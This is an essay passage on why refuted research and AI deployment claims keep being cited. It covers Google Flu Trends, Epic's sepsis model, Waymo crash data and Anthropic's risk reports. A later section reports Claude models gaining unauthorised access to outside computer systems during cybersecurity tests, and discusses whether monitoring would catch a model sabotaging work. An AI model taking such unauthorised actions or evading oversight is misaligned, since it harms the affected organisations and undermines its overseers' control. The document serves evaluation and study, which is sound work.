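Kühberger's figures show that citations fall after a retraction, but not that the journal's notice is the cause. A retraction can also lead to news stories, blog posts and conversations between colleagues. In *Too official to be effective*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2023) studied these unofficial channels using a natural experiment, a comparison created by events instead of random assignment. An earlier version of the work drew on evidence from Retraction Watch, which began as a blog. As their title implies, they doubt that official notices are enough. Publicity may have caused some of the fall Kühberger measured, which would make his results easier to reconcile with theirs.

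Alabrese (2022), in *Bad Science*, also found signs that publicity affects citations. Articles that were popular in the media when they came out lost many citations once journals retracted them, and the citations they still received became more accurate. Coverage may not always help, though, because a news story can also bring a paper new readers who never hear about the retraction.

Memon, West and O'Connor (2026), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, tested an explanation for why a finding's fame might make it easier to retract. The explanation comes from a computer model in which people pass news to their acquaintances. Everyone starts out unaware of a false finding, may come to believe it, and may later hear that it was retracted. The model assumes people pass on the retraction only to those who already believe the finding, since it would mean little to anyone else. In the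 model, news of a retraction therefore spreads best when the false finding is already widely known.

To see whether this happens in practice, they matched 5,256 retracted papers to unretracted ones from the same journal, year and field with the same number of citations by the year of retraction. The most cited papers lost the most citations, which is almost inevitable because they had more to lose. Proportional loss is a fairer test, and it also tended to be larger for papers with more citations. But among papers with at least one citation, the difference was statistically significant only between those with 1–8 and those with more than 30. Highly cited papers also got more attention online around the time they were retracted.

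In the model, retractions also work better when they come late, because more people have heard of the finding by then. In Kühberger's data, however, the proportional loss was larger after early retractions. Waiting for a false claim to become famous before retracting it is therefore not a good strategy, although news of the retraction may then reach more people.

### A warning at the moment of citing

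None of these studies shows what an author would do if a warning appeared just as they were about to cite a discredited paper. *FLoRA-Notify* (Wallrich, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial that comes close to testing this. The team will look for preprints that cite studies others have tried to replicate and, for some of these preprints, email the authors about the replications. They will then check whether a later version of the preprint cites a replication or drops the original study.

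This design avoids RetractoBot's main problem because the emails reach people who can still change the text, and the researchers then check that same text. The researchers will also assign everyone in a co-author network to the same group, so that people who got the email are less likely to tell colleagues in the control group. But dropping a citation after a successful replication would also count as an improvement, so the main result won't show how many people stopped relying on a claim that had failed. The emails also arrive after the authors have built their argument.

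A warning could come earlier, while the author is still writing. The same team has built an add-on for the reference manager Zotero that shows users replications of the studies in their library, as Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler describe in *Did you know this study was replicated?* A trial could use similar software for retracted papers. Whenever an author inserted a reference to one, the program would randomly do one of three things:

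- insert the reference as usual;
- add a link that the author could click to check the paper's status;
- show a warning that a journal had retracted the paper, and why.

Researchers would then read the finished articles to see whether the authors had dropped the citation, mentioned the retraction or still cited the paper as proof. Careful authors who had missed the news should respond to both the link and the warning. Authors who don't check would ignore the link but respond to the warning. If rewards matter most, many authors would see the warning and cite the paper anyway, especially when their argument depended on it.

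Zotero already warns its users about retractions, and turning that off for some of them would be hard to justify. A program without such warnings would be a better choice for a trial, because the control group would lose nothing. The program would need a great many users, since few references are to retracted papers.

Someone would first have to write the warnings for AI systems. Researchers could list systems known to have failed, write a short, sourced account of each, and show the relevant account to a random half of the authors who add a paper about one of these systems to their references. If those authors cited the systems as successes less often than the others did, that would be good evidence that missing or hard-to-find records are part of the problem.

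## Whether a published refutation changes how a system is cited

Nobody has yet tested whether warnings about failed AI systems change how authors cite those systems, but critics have published prominent papers about a few of them. If authors cite failures as successes mainly because they can't find a record of what went wrong, these papers should lead them to cite the systems as failures. The papers should make less difference if authors rarely check or prefer good news. The best-known case is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels in the United States from Google searches.

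### How Google Flu Trends worked

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but its figures come out one to two weeks late. Google's engineers hoped to fill the gap with search data, which they could process within about a day.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how they did it. They took the 50 million most common US searches and worked out what share of all searches each one made up, week by week, in nine regions. They then tested each search separately to see how well it matched the CDC's figures, using this formula:

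logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, Q is the search's share of all searches, and ε is the error. The logit of P is the natural logarithm of P / (1 − P). The computer calculated the values of β₀ and β₁ that best fit the official figures.

The researchers ranked the searches by how well the formula estimated weeks left out of the fitting, and found that combining the top 45 worked best. All 45 were related to flu or similar illnesses. Of the next 55, 19 were not, including searches about high school basketball, whose season overlaps with flu season. Adding "oscar nominations", in 81st place, made the estimates much worse.

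The researchers fitted the final model to 1,152 data points, one for each of 128 weeks in each of the nine regions. In a test on 42 later weeks, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. The Nature article concluded that searches could accurately estimate flu levels one to two weeks before the official reports. It also warned that the system was not a replacement for traditional surveillance and that worried but healthy people might search more during a pandemic, pushing the estimates too high.

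A correlation of 0.97 is easy to misread because it shows that two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not that they are the same size. Estimates that were always exactly double the official figures would have a correlation of 1.

### Too low in 2009, too high in 2013

Google launched Google Flu Trends in November 2008. A new flu virus, H1N1, reached the United States the following spring, and the system missed the first wave almost entirely. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) measured the size of the wave by adding up how far each week's figure was above its normal level. The total was 10.3 percentage points in the official data and 0.3 in Google Flu Trends.

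Cook, Conrad and two colleagues (2011), three of them at Google and one at the CDC, offer some likely reasons in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*. Nearly half of the model's search volume was about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and people searched for these less than expected during the pandemic. The virus also arrived in spring, when people with flu may use different words than they do in winter.

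Cook and colleagues found that the model's correlation with official data was 0.29 for the first wave but 0.91 for March to December as a whole, because the larger second wave dominated the calculation. They concluded that the model "performed well" before and during the pandemic, though less well than its replacement. Olson and colleagues found "substantial flaws". Both papers cover the same events, so an author could cite one as evidence of success or the other as evidence of failure.

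Google introduced the replacement in September 2009. It used about 160 searches, with much more weight on flu symptoms. Its correlation for the first wave was 0.95, but Google had used data from those months to build the model, so this was not a prediction.

In the winter of 2012–13, the new model made the opposite mistake. At the peak, it put flu-like illness at 10.6% of doctor visits, against an official 6.1%. Olson and colleagues found that it overstated the excess illness over the whole season by a factor of 2.68. Its estimates still had a correlation of about 0.95 with the official figures, so anyone who judged the system by correlation alone would have thought it was working.

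### The critique in Science

In March 2014, four social scientists published an analysis in Science that became the standard critique of Google Flu Trends. They found that Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011, and named two causes, "big data hubris" and "algorithm dynamics". *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a follow-up, restates both.

"The Parable of Google Flu" uses "big data hubris" to mean treating a huge quantity of data as a substitute for traditional data instead of an addition to it. Google's engineers used the CDC's figures to train the model but not to adjust its estimates during the season. They also compared 50 million candidate searches with 1,152 data points, so some searches would fit by chance or merely because they peaked in winter. The 1,152 points provided less evidence than their number suggests, because they covered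 only four winters and flu tends to rise in all nine regions at around the same time. The later test weeks could not reveal which searches fit merely because they peaked in winter, since flu peaked in winter that year too.

Algorithm dynamics means that Google kept changing the search engine that produced the data. Google reported in 2011 that it had begun to suggest related searches, and in 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Someone who looked up the flu might then click on a suggested search about treatments, which would increase the number of flu searches even though no one else had caught the flu.

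The evidence for this second cause is circumstantial. The critics found that searches about treating flu and telling it apart from a cold rose and fell with the system's errors. But Google had never published its 45 search terms, so the critics could not rerun the model to check. They thought the usual explanation, alarming news coverage, could not account for more than two years of high estimates.

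Simpler methods did better because flu levels usually change gradually. If 4% of visits were for flu-like illness two weeks ago, and the figure normally rises by half a point at that time of year, 4.5% is a sensible guess for today. The critics compared three methods:

| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
| Older CDC data and the time of year | 0.311 |
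| Both combined | 0.232 |

The combined method also used the recent errors in Google's estimates. If the estimate was too high one week, it was likely to be too high the next, so a model could subtract the predictable error.

### The case for the defence

The combined method's error was about 25% lower than that of the CDC data alone, so the searches did contain useful information. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, also report that adding Google's estimates to past flu data cut the error by 16.0% to 52.7% on data not used to fit the model.

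*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) argues that the system's reputation as an example of hubris is "probably misplaced". Most critics had judged its estimates against the CDC's final figures, but in real time officials have only preliminary figures, which the CDC revises as late reports arrive. The fair question is therefore whether Google's estimates or the preliminary figures came closer to the final ones.

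The preliminary figures were still more accurate than Google's estimates. Even excluding the 2012–13 season, when Google's estimates were very inaccurate, their average squared error was 2.5 times as large. But when Kandula and Shaman corrected each estimate using data from the previous three weeks, the error fell by 44%, to below that of the preliminary figures. In 2012–13 it fell by 80%. The corrected estimates also improved forecasts for the following weeks in all but two regions. According to *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts*, the benefits are limited when the forecasting model is already good.

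These results still support a weaker claim than the one in Nature. Search data help estimate flu when researchers combine them with official data, but Google Flu Trends did not reliably measure flu by itself. An author can accurately cite Google Flu Trends for the weaker claim.

Google eventually took the critics' advice. In *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, Stefansen (2014) admits that the system had "significantly overpredicted" in 2012–13 and announces a model that would use CDC data throughout the season. *The new thing in Google Flu Trends is traditional data* (2014) links the change to the criticism in *Science*.

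Less than a year later, Google stopped publishing estimates. Its announcement, *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015), presents this as a way to help research institutions build their own models and doesn't mention the errors. MobiHealthNews' *Google Flu Trends website shuts down* reports that Google also denied losing confidence in the data's accuracy. Someone who read only the 2009 article and the closing announcement wouldn't learn that the system had failed.

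### How later papers cite it

Researchers still cite the 2009 article. *The Times They Are A-Changin'*, a November 2026 paper about Google's yearly lists of popular searches, lists it as a reference. Passages that discuss the system are more informative than a reference list.

*Learning from pandemics*, a recent paper on tracking disease with online data, comes closest to citing Google Flu Trends as proof of benefit. Its introduction credits the system with having "showcased the potential of online-based surveillance" by predicting both the timing and the magnitude of flu activity, although its worst errors were in magnitude. The next sentence describes the system's reports as not relying on clinical data. That is true of the original weekly estimates, but Google trained the model behind them on reports from doctors.

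*Social media*, a paper on new tools for detecting outbreaks, describes Google's flu-tracking system as a past failure, reporting that Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015 after overestimating flu. But it also says the system was initially "97% accurate", which looks like a misreading of the 0.97 correlation. Even authors who know a system failed can exaggerate how well it worked at first.

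Flu forecasters have used the estimates while acknowledging their faults. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework*, written while the service was still running, mentions the criticism but uses Google's estimates in place of official figures that were late or likely to change. This was reasonable because earlier research had found the estimates helpful when combined with CDC data. Kandula and Shaman also describe the errors at length before trying to correct them.

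*Association between Air Pollution and Hemoptysis*, a Spanish study of why people cough up blood, used Google Flu Trends estimates to measure flu in Catalonia and described the system as highly correlated with conventional data. The researchers had no other source of flu data for their area, and they downloaded the estimates in January 2013, a month before *Nature* reported that the system's US figures were more than double the official ones. Wrong estimates could do more damage in a study like this than in a paper that only mentions the system in its introduction, because they could change the results.

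Leaving out the Spanish study, whose authors collected their data too early to have read the main critique, three of these four papers mention the errors or the criticism where they discuss the system, as one would expect if the refutation had changed how the system is cited. But even if the four were a random sample, the true share of papers that do this could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. They are not a random sample, and all four are about tracking disease, a field where people are especially likely to know what happened. Business writers looking for an example of big data may be less careful.

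A proper study would randomly sample a few hundred citations to the 2009 article, some from before February 2013 and some from after March 2014. The people sorting them should not know the dates. They would also need to sort citations to a similar article that nobody refuted, since authors may describe any new technology less enthusiastically as it ages.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the records software used by more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published the refutation mentioned earlier, after testing the program on nearly 40,000 hospital stays.

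Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the program gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Michigan researchers found an AUC of 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the program also missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, which means its sensitivity was about 33%. It raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Among 1,000 patients, it would flag roughly 180, of whom about 22 would have sepsis, and it would miss about 43 others who had it.

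Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to identify cases and dated the onset to when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A program trained this way learns partly to predict what doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the CDC's and excluded scores generated after a doctor had acted.

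Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that was not clinically meaningful. A hospital buying an early warning system would care more about the Michigan figure, because an alert comes too late to help if doctors are already treating the patient.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Andrew Wong and Singh had also worked on the 2021 study. To compare the versions fairly, they set each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

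| Measure, across the four health systems | Original version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version is clearly better, and its AUC is in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. It still produces so many false alarms that staff would have to look into 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. The test left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the program is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The researchers did not test whether the program saves lives.

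Citations are harder to judge because the model has two versions. A paper that used the 2021 study to show that Epic's newest model fails would be out of date, just like one that cites an abandoned system as still in use. But the old criticism still matters to many hospitals. According to Epic figures cited by Wong and colleagues, 95 health care organisations used the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original.

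Recent papers mostly take account of the refutation. Wong and colleagues describe the original as performing poorly in several outside tests. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from June 2026, gives a more mixed picture, with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, and describes the second version as "reportedly" better. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for sepsis, warns that performance in real hospitals "can be inconsistent", but does not name Epic in that passage, so a reader would not learn there which product had done badly.

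None of these passages presents the original version as a success. But as with Google Flu Trends, they were written by people who study the subject closely. Two of the three papers test Epic's program, so the researchers almost certainly knew about the earlier tests.

### Failed replications in psychology

Few refutations get as much attention as these two, but psychology offers a larger sample of ordinary ones, although the claims are about human behaviour and not AI. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, von Hippel (2022) tracked citations to 98 articles that selective journals had published in 2008. In 2015, other researchers published attempts to replicate the studies, some successful and others not. To account for a paper's age, von Hippel compared the change in citations after failed replications with the change after successful ones.

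Failed replications reduced citations by 5% to 9% on average, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Clark and colleagues estimated a 14% decline for 228 psychology papers that failed to replicate, and the decline grew over time. By these estimates, a paper that would otherwise receive 20 citations a year would lose one to three of them. Kühberger found a 59% gap after retractions in a different set of papers, which would mean a loss of about 12.

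Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original studies also cited the replication. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found 12%, partly because they also counted authors who mentioned other conflicting evidence.

Authors can have good reasons to keep citing a study after a failed replication. As von Hippel points out, one failure doesn't prove the original finding was false. But this can't explain why so few mention the replication at all, since an author who disagreed with it could say why.

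Von Hippel's explanation is that search engines such as Google Scholar favour papers with many citations, so the original appears above the newer study that contradicts it. Under his proposed remedies, as summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Methods*, authors would have to cite replications alongside the original findings, databases would rank replications higher, and software would check reference lists for studies that others had tried to repeat.

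### Comparing loud and quiet endings

Newspapers covered the problems with Watson for Oncology, but no journal article refuted it as the Science critique refuted Google Flu Trends. Recent medical reviews still describe Watson for Oncology as in use or don't mention that it was discontinued, whereas most of the passages about Google Flu Trends and Epic's original model mention their problems. This difference supports the idea that a citable refutation helps correct later citations. The psychology studies suggest that a refutation helps much less when few people hear of it.

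But with so few systems, other differences could explain the pattern. The medical reviews cover dozens of products, while specialists wrote most of the papers on flu and sepsis. General reviews that mention Google Flu Trends in a single line might describe it no more accurately than they describe Watson.

Some systems are much easier to refute than others. The CDC published a figure that anyone could compare with Google's estimate for the same week, and Google left its old estimates online, so Kandula and Shaman could test them again four years after the service ended. Hospitals could check Epic's alerts against their own patients' records. Watson for Oncology recommended treatments, and a patient receives only one course of treatment, so nobody could see how the same patient would have done on a different one. Systems that leave no record of their use are even harder to refute. A clear outcome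 makes a refutation easier to write and readers easier to persuade, so comparing these systems cannot separate the effect of the published paper from the effect of the outcome.

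## How AI safety researchers should weigh published deployment evidence

AI safety researchers rely on deployment claims to estimate whether safeguards work in real use, such as whether a company's monitoring would catch a model sabotaging its work. They also use these claims to estimate how fast organisations are adopting AI, because a flaw in a widely used system can harm more people, and how much AI speeds up research, because faster progress leaves less time to make the next systems safe.

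A researcher who trusts a safeguard too much may help justify releasing a dangerous model, and one who underestimates the speed of AI research may prepare too late. Some of the best-known numbers on these questions have turned out to be unreliable, including the 44% rise in discoveries reported in the Toner-Rodgers preprint and the claims that 80% or 95% of AI projects fail.

### What a success paper is worth

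Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the system works, divided by the probability of seeing it if it doesn't. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and should not change a researcher's estimate of whether the system works.

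Suppose that 100 companies each deploy a different program to catch misbehaving AI agents, and that 40 of the programs work. Developers publish a paper reporting success for 30 of the 40 that work, but also for 18 of the 60 that don't. The likelihood ratio of a success paper is:

(30 / 40) / (18 / 60) = 2.5

The odds that the program works rise from 40/60 to about 1.67, or a 62.5% chance. Counting gives the same answer, since 30 of the 48 programs with success papers work.

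Now suppose a researcher checks the status of those 48 programs and finds that companies still use 24 of the 30 that work and 3 of the 18 that don't. If a program is still in use, the chance that it works rises to 24 out of 27, or 89%. If it isn't, the chance falls to 6 out of 21, or 29%.

That 29% is lower than the 40% the researcher started with, so a reader who finds a success paper about a program that nobody uses any more should be less confident that the program works than a reader with no information. The paper is still some evidence that the program works, since only 10 of the 52 programs without one work (19%).

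Nobody has a good estimate of the share of real AI deployments that work, so it makes sense to try several starting points. With the same likelihood ratios, the results are:

| Share of deployments that work | After a success paper | Success paper, still in use | Success paper, no longer in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 75% | 13% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 89% | 29% |
| 60% | 79% | 95% | 47% |

The status check is this informative only because the imaginary companies drop most programs that fail. Real organisations may keep using them. More than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model four years after the Michigan study. If the imaginary companies kept 12 of their 18 failures instead of 3, finding a program still in use would raise the chance that it works from 62.5% to only 67%.

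Repetition can mislead a reader much more. Suppose five review articles praise one of the programs, all citing the same success paper. A reader who took them for five independent studies would multiply the odds by 2.5 five times and conclude that the program was more than 98% likely to work. But reviewers who don't check whether the program failed are just as likely to cite the paper if it did, so each of their reviews has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 62.5%. A review adds information only if the reviewers would have left the program out after learning that it failed. Several reviews include Watson for Oncology, which suggests this isn't a safe assumption.

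### A procedure for checking a claim

Most researchers do not have time to investigate every reference, so they should start with the claims their conclusions depend on. They should do the quick checks first, because a bad result may make the slower ones unnecessary.

1. Find the original study. Follow the references back to the people who collected the data, and treat all the articles that rely on those data as one piece of evidence.
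2. Check the study's status. Look at the current page of the journal or archive, not a saved PDF, and search Retraction Watch's database. Then search for the system's name together with words such as "validation" or "replication", since a refutation may not be linked to the study.
3. Check the system's status. Search news stories and the vendor's website to find out whether the system is still in use, in which version, and if not, why it ended. If the search finds nothing, record the status as unknown.
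4. Ask what the researchers measured and who they worked for. Agreement with experts is not a benefit to patients, and a benchmark score is not a gain in productivity.
5. Look for an outside evaluation. Find out what data the evaluators saw and whether the developer could change their text.
6. Date the claim. State the period and version that the data cover in the same sentence as the result.

Much of the evidence about the most advanced AI comes from companies' own reports, which no journal will retract, so the last three steps matter most.

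### Anthropic's account of its own safeguards

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains why the company thinks its Claude models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. One section covers misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Part of the argument is that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage, and a long appendix describes how the monitoring works.

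The public version of Anthropic's risk report leaves out some of the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the fuller internal version. Its review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), concluded that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and training. The review called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

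An author could accurately write that outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but should not cite the review as proof that the safeguards work. The reviewers based their conclusion on the models' lack of ability, and models that are safe only for that reason become less safe as they improve. The conclusion covers models that existed in mid-July and should not be applied to later ones without a new assessment.

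Even a company with excellent monitoring might keep examples of what it missed private, because describing them could help someone evade it. Withholding evidence is therefore not in itself a sign that the evidence is bad. This case is informative because people who had seen the examples reported which conclusion they supported.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they relied on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Even an unused veto matters, because readers can't know how many other reviews never appeared. When a review is published under a veto, readers should be more suspicious of its praise than of its criticism, since a company has more reason to block criticism.

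Arrangements for outside evaluation can differ greatly, even between the same two organisations. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had been able to edit the summary before METR approved the final text. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much faster the company's research had become.

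| METR's work | Main evidence METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic's answers to questions and its scores on 212 benchmarks, plus a few tests by METR | Could review and edit the summary |
| Misalignment, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| Research speed, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews, over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

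METR had by far the best access for the November study, but readers can check little of the evidence behind it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

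The results show why it matters exactly what was measured. In its August public report, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the internal version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it said a figure above two was plausible.

METR concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny notes that METR would not be surprised if the true factor were near 1.3 or 3. The main calculation used an index of benchmark scores and gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

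"Twice as fast" describes the models' progress, whatever caused it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase over the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 1), which fits Anthropic's public statement. Citing METR as showing that AI has doubled the speed of research would overstate what it found.

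Quoting only half of a two-part conclusion can also mislead readers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and adds in the same sentence that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Company reports can change after publication. METR (2026) issued an original and an updated review of a section of Anthropic's February report because it expected the company to revise the public text. Anyone who cites such a report should save a copy and record its date.

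### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes some of the best deployment evidence for any AI system. By its own analysis, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas:

1 − 0.67 / 3.77 ≈ 0.82

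The figure of 82% fewer injury crashes comes from an analysis of Waymo's crash data. Unlike the studies of Watson for Oncology, this analysis counts an outcome that matters to the public. Federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

The human rate needs more care, because people don't report all their crashes to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Waymo makes no adjustment for crashes in which an airbag inflated and still finds 82% fewer, so its overall finding of fewer crashes doesn't depend on the adjustment.

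An outside evaluation had similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would typically report to the police. The 68% figure varied a lot by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

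The IIHS did its own analysis, but it used mileage data that Waymo shares voluntarily. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, also depended on the company's records. One reporter looked at 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. That detail is useful, but it comes from Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes.

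On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). By the end of the month it had also issued two recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

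The 82% figure covers only surface streets, because Waymo had too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. These events therefore don't refute it, but it also isn't evidence that the cars are safe on freeways. Even if the figure had included freeways, it would have missed the November incidents, because driving into a closed construction zone without hitting anything does not count as a crash.

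A driverless car that blocks an ambulance can do harm without appearing in any crash statistics. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that in July the head of the US road safety regulator wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency services.

The date of the data also matters. Waymo's figures combine all its software versions up to June, so a new fault could take a long time to show up in the average. But the construction problem dates back to at least June, when Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software could let them enter a closed freeway construction zone, according to Claims Journal. The November incidents suggest that the fix was incomplete, although they may have had a different cause.

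An accurate citation would therefore be narrow: "On surface streets in five US areas, through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, according to the company's own analysis." This would be good evidence about city driving but weak evidence about whether driverless cars are ready for freeways.

### Checking reports of failure

Safety researchers may be especially tempted to accept reports of AI failures because these reports support their case for caution. The same procedure applies to them. The 80% failure rate doesn't pass the first step because RAND only cited it, and the 95% figure has problems at the fourth.

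Authors can also misuse a well-documented failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests, without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of a configuration error. It would therefore be a mistake to cite these cases as proof that Claude attacks companies when customers use it.

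Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The four cases are better evidence for the concern that a model could make the same mistake outside a test. But a single outside partner built all the tests, so the cases are less independent than they look and are weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

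A company has little reason to invent break-ins by its own models, so its admission of them is more credible than a success story from the same company. The company may still undercount them. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it noticed a set it had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A paper that cites the July announcement will report three incidents instead of four. Anthropic found the fourth partly because an outside organisation had asked to see the records.

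### How much evidence to demand

One response to all these problems is heavy discounting, which means ignoring a deployment claim until independent researchers confirm it. This rule is simple, would have protected people from the Toner-Rodgers preprint, and gives developers a reason to allow outside tests. However, it throws away information. In the example of the 100 companies, an unconfirmed success paper still raised the chance that a program worked from 40% to 62.5%.

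Strict standards for evidence of danger can also be harmful. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that if governments demand too much proof before regulating AI, they will neglect risks that are hard to study. It points out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and recommends that governments start with rules that help produce evidence about the risks.

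A researcher can usually doubt a company's claim that its safeguard works and also support precautions before anyone has proved that the safeguard fails. These positions conflict when a claim is both good news for a company and a warning to everyone else, such as the claim that AI research has sped up. Someone who discounts METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted the evidence may end up assuming that research is moving at its old pace. Nobody has confirmed that assumption either, and acting on it could leave too little time to prepare.

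The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision. Suppose that a backup safeguard costs $1 million, and that it would prevent a loss of $20 million if the main safeguard failed. The backup is worth buying if the chance of failure is above:

1 / 20 = 5%

In the earlier example, a program that had a success paper and was still in use had an 89% chance of working. The remaining 11% chance of failure is more than enough reason to buy the backup, but an 89% chance of working also more than justifies spending a week testing the program. Someone who required the same standard of proof for both decisions would get one of them wrong.

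A government that acts on weak evidence may burden useful products to prevent a danger that turns out to be imaginary, and its rules can be hard to repeal. That is a reason to start with rules that produce evidence, which are useful whether or not the danger is real. For example, the IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the other driverless car companies do not publish their mileage. Requiring them to publish it would cost little and would show whether their cars are as safe as Waymo's.
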